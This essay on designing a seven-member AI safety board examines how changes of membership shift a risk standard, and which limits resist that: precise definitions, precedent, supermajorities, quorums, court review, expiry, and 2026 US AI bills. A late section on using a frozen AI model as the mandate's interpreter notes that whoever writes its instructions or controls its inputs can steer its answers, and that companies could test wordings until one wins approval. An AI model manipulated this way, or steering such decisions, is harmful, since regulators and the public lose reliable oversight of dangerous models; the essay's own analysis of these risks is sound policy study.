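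Suppose the parliament replaced "unreasonable risk" with "more than a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in the first year". Seven members who all preferred a 5 per cent limit would still have to refuse a model with a 2 per cent chance. They would keep some discretion over what counts as a serious accident and how likely one is.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines catastrophic risk exactly but leaves the test for a developer's precautions open to judgment. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of both.

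Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an accident that kills 100 people, but should also save five lives by speeding up drug trials. The average loss from the accident is 0.2 lives, so an official who compares averages would accept the model, while one who gives extra weight to disasters might refuse it under the same definition.

Exact numbers also make policy drift more likely as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and an official could raise that threshold but never lower it. New officials could therefore narrow the Act's coverage themselves, but would need a new statute to widen it.

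A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same threshold but lets the energy secretary only propose a new definition. Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. New officials couldn't widen or narrow the definition on their own, but policy drift would follow if Congress never voted.

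Precise wording may also lose votes. In September 2026 senators were discussing a duty on AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Even with such a general word, the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

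### Precedent

A body that follows precedent decides a new case as it decided similar earlier ones, unless it has a strong reason not to. Precedent constrains new members well when a higher body reviews their decisions. For example, lower courts kept applying Humphrey's Executor until the Supreme Court overruled it.

A body at the top of its hierarchy has no higher authority to hold it to its past decisions. The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth studied US Supreme Court justices who had dissented from a landmark ruling. In later cases on the same issue, those justices followed the ruling only about one time in ten. This is a hard test of precedent because the justices had already rejected the ruling, but new members chosen for their philosophy often disagree with past decisions too.

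Precedent can even help a new majority. Each decision that narrowed Humphrey's Executor became a precedent itself, and by 2026 the Court could argue that keeping the old case would mean departing from nearly everything it had decided since. New members of the AI board could do the same by making a series of small exceptions, then citing them against the original rule. But strict respect for precedent would give the board's first members more influence than anyone after them, including over questions they got wrong.

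### The duty to explain a change

US federal agencies can change a policy, but courts expect them to acknowledge the change. The leading case is FCC v. Fox (2009). For years, the Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on television. It then decided that a single one could be indecent and applied the new policy to two live Fox broadcasts. The Supreme Court upheld the change 5–4. Under the ruling, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, that the statute permits the new policy, and that there are good reasons for it, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

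An agency must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied on the old policy. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer went further, arguing that the agency should explain why it had changed its mind as well as why the new policy made sense.

The Supreme Court applied this duty in Encino Motorcars v. Navarro (2016), where it refused to defer to a new Labor Department rule because the department had reversed its longstanding view on overtime pay at car dealerships with almost no explanation. In 2020 the Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end DACA, a programme that protects people from deportation if they came to the United States as children. Officials had not considered how far those people had come to depend on the programme. The administration could still try again to end it if it gave better reasons.

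In FDA v. Wages and White Lion (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had changed its requirements after they submitted their applications. They lost on that point, partly because the agency had committed itself to very little in its earlier guidance. It would be just as hard to show that a board had changed its reading of "unreasonable" if it had never written that reading down.

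The duty is therefore good at exposing unacknowledged changes, but it does little to stop members from making changes openly. The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case would probably have satisfied it, because Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador acknowledged the old order and answered it point by point. Some judges approve of this. In a 1983 case about car safety rules, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits. The duty also delays changes, whether they are good or bad.

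### Five votes instead of four

Suppose the AI board's rulebook sets a limit of 1 per cent. The members must release a model below the limit and refuse one above it, and four votes decide whether a model is above or below it. Changing the limit now takes five votes, and no member votes to move it past the level they favour. As before, the government fills each vacancy with someone who would accept 5 per cent.

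| Change of members | Limits members favour | Limit if four votes can change it | Limit if it takes five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5 replaces the 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Another 5 replaces the 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Another 5 replaces the 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Another 5 replaces the 1 | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

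The first replacement changes nothing because only four members then want a higher limit, but the second brings that number to five. With one vacancy a year, the extra vote delays the full shift by a year.

The five-vote rule also delays a return to the old limit. Suppose the government loses office after its second appointment, when the limit is 2 per cent, and its successor replaces two of the members who favour 5 per cent with people who favour 1. Four members then want to go back to 1 per cent, which would be enough under simple majority. Under the five-vote rule, the limit stays at 2 per cent until a third such vacancy. A supermajority rule protects whatever standard is in force, including one that new members have just introduced.

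The labour board's three-vote custom delayed its new majority by only a few months in 2026, while the whaling commission's three-quarters rule has protected the moratorium for decades.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the president's party usually gets only a bare majority on US commissions, so a supermajority rule would force it to win over someone from the other side. After Slaughter, whether the rule still has that effect depends on how it counts votes. If it requires four-fifths of the members in office, a president can dismiss the opposition and satisfy the rule with two votes out of two. If it requires four votes on a five-seat commission, dismissing the opposition leaves the commission unable to act.

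Members can also evade the five-vote rule by keeping the limit and adopting a testing method that gives lower estimates, unless the rule covers testing methods too.

### Quorums

A quorum requirement prevents a few remaining members from acting in the name of the whole body. If the FTC had needed three members present, Ferguson and Meador could not have cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statutes of many commissions set no quorum. Adding one would also give the Senate some influence over an agency, since the Senate could decline to confirm nominees until the agency had too few members to act.

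But the same quorum rule lets anyone who can dismiss members shut a body down. In 2025 Trump could have won control of the labour board by filling two vacancies. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court upholds for now Trump's firing of two independent agency officials* (2025) reported that he instead dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, which left the board without its quorum of three. Trump was removing large numbers of officials at the time, and another dismissal left the Merit Systems Protection Board without a quorum too. That board hears complaints from federal employees who believe they lost their jobs for partisan reasons.

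### Publication, outside review and expiry

Published votes and dissents don't directly restrain a majority, but they give outsiders advance notice of what the next majority may do. Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case foreshadowed the 2025 order and supplied much of its reasoning. Publication can therefore also speed up a shift once the dissenter has the votes.

Courts offer a stronger check. Until 2024, US judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the agency had previously read it another way. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves, which leaves new commissioners less room to reinterpret a statute. The ruling matters less for a word like "unreasonable", because a legislature may use such a word to leave the judgement to the agency. Courts also gain new members,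 who can change their rulings, as the fate of Humphrey's Executor shows.

Outside review also tends to check stricter enforcement more than laxer enforcement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to make a written finding and publish the final order. A federal court in Washington could set the order aside as arbitrary, so a newly strict secretary would soon have to defend the change before a judge. The bill requires no finding if a licensed evaluator reports such a risk and the secretary does nothing. US courts also usually decline to review a decision not to enforce the law, so a newly lenient secretary might never have to explain the change.

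A draft bill from Anthropic goes further in the same direction. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

Expiry dates force each new set of officials to decide again whether to keep an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renews the final order with a fresh finding based on current facts. But a secretary who disagrees with a predecessor's order can let it expire, and would have to notify only congressional committees.

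If the AI board's limit expired every few years, the rule for what happens after expiry would determine which members gain. If no model could be sold without a limit in force, the strict members could refuse to renew it until the others accepted a lower figure. If any model could be sold, the lenient members could wait for the limit to expire. Requiring five votes for renewal would make this worse, because three members could then block it.

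### What the AI bills of 2026 provide

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the autumn of 2026, and most would place few limits on new officials. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST to design evaluations and recommend good practice. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would put the federal testing centre into statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would create a cabinet-level agency with an expert advisory board.

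| Proposal | Who chooses the decision-makers | Terms and removal | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary decides, and appoints an under secretary for AI security | No rules for the under secretary | None, because one person decides |
| Secure AI Development Act | Five officials each select members, and the commerce secretary adds outside experts | Up to three years, renewable once; removal for breaching the conflict-of-interest policy or failing to get security clearance | Majority of those present and voting |
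| Great American AI Act (draft) | The commerce secretary appoints the centre's director | None reported | None reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not in the sponsors' summary |

The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to consult the under secretary before suspending a model, but the under secretary does not have to agree. One new appointment could therefore change how the government interprets "imminent". The bill does require a yearly review of its main regulations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced.

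Warner's bill would spread the first appointments among several officials, and the board would then largely choose its own successors. When a member leaves early, the chair nominates a replacement, from the same category if practicable, and a majority must approve. The bill lets the board set its quorum in its bylaws. With 15 members and a quorum of eight, four votes could settle a question if two of the eight abstained. The bill does require minutes and public disclosure of members' financial and employment ties.

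The Great American AI Act's override of state AI laws would also expire after three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Congress would have to vote again to extend the override.

### AI systems as interpreters of a mandate

All these rules assume that a changing group of people will continue to interpret the mandate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could make that assumption false. It could preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values without loss, and institutions built on it could pursue those values competently for millions of years or more.

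The AI board's founding members might train a model on the statute, their debates and their first 200 decisions, and store an exact copy. Whenever later members disagreed about what "unreasonable" means, they would submit the case to the copy and accept its answer. The copy would remain when members retired, its interpretation wouldn't shift toward new members' views, and no minister could appoint a replacement. Current models can apply a written standard to a long case file, so a version of this needs no further breakthrough.

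Someone has to choose the model, and that choice amounts to a permanent appointment, because two models trained on the same 200 decisions may agree on all of them and still differ on the next case. The developer would probably be a company that the board regulates. Whoever writes the model's instructions or decides which facts it receives can also change its answers without changing the stored copy. Companies could test different wordings on a similar model until they found one that won approval.

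Anthropic writes a "constitution" for its model Claude and published a revised version in January 2026 (Reason, 2026). Hall's *The Enlightened Absolutists* responds to such documents by arguing that good written values need institutions that deter people from abandoning them. Frederick the Great of Prussia believed in religious tolerance and a free press, but his beliefs could not bind the next king. A frozen interpreter has the same weakness if one person can switch it off or replace it.

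If nobody can replace the interpreter, the opposite objection applies, because a fixed reading preserves mistakes. An interpreter faithful to the Supreme Court of 1896 would have kept approving racial segregation. The founders of an AI board would be fixing their views on a technology they barely understood, and as models changed, the fixed reading would produce policy drift. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such lock-in is feasible, not that it is desirable.

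A more modest use of the frozen model avoids most of these problems. The model could judge each case alongside the members, without a vote, and the board could publish how often the model and the members disagree. If they disagreed more often after several appointments, that would be a reason to look for a shift, but it wouldn't settle who was right.

### A design for the seven-member board

The parliament could combine these limits as follows, on top of staggered terms and whatever protection from removal the constitution allows.

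| Rule | Shift it would catch | Shift it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The statute caps the board's limit at 2 per cent | A majority that wants 5 | A rise from 1 to 2 |
| Changing the limit or the testing method takes five of the seven seats | A change that depends on one appointment | A change that five members support, which the rule then protects |
| Finding that a model meets the limit takes four of the seven seats | Approvals by two or three members left after dismissals | A shutdown caused by emptying seats |
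| Members must name any earlier decision they depart from and give reasons | A silent change of reading | A change that members defend openly |
| The board publishes votes, dissents, waived tests and models it chose not to examine | A change in daily practice | Private pressure on members or staff |
| Courts can review approvals, refusals and failures to decide | Decisions outside the statute, or without an honest reason | A move from one reasonable reading to another |
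| The limit goes back to parliament every six years and stays in force until parliament votes | An entrenched shift, or policy drift | A shift that parliament likes or ignores |
| The board compares its decisions each year with a frozen AI model and repeats its archived-case tests | A gradual shift over many appointments | A change on questions that the old cases never raised |

If a government again replaced the four strictest members with people who favour 5 per cent, the limit would stay at 1 per cent after the first appointment, rise to 2 per cent after the second and rise no further.

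The design would be slow in an emergency. After a serious accident, four members might want to halve the limit at once but lack the fifth vote they need. The parliament could let four members lower the limit for 90 days, renewable once. Lowering the limit would then be easier than raising it, so the voting rules would partly favor a cautious philosophy. A parliament more worried about delaying new medicines might reasonably leave this exception out.

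Staff judgement is the hardest thing to constrain, because a chair who chooses the testers can still influence results near the limit even if the method is fixed. The board could require a second estimate from an outside team for any model between half and twice the limit. This would cost money and add some weeks of delay, and somebody would have to appoint the outside team.
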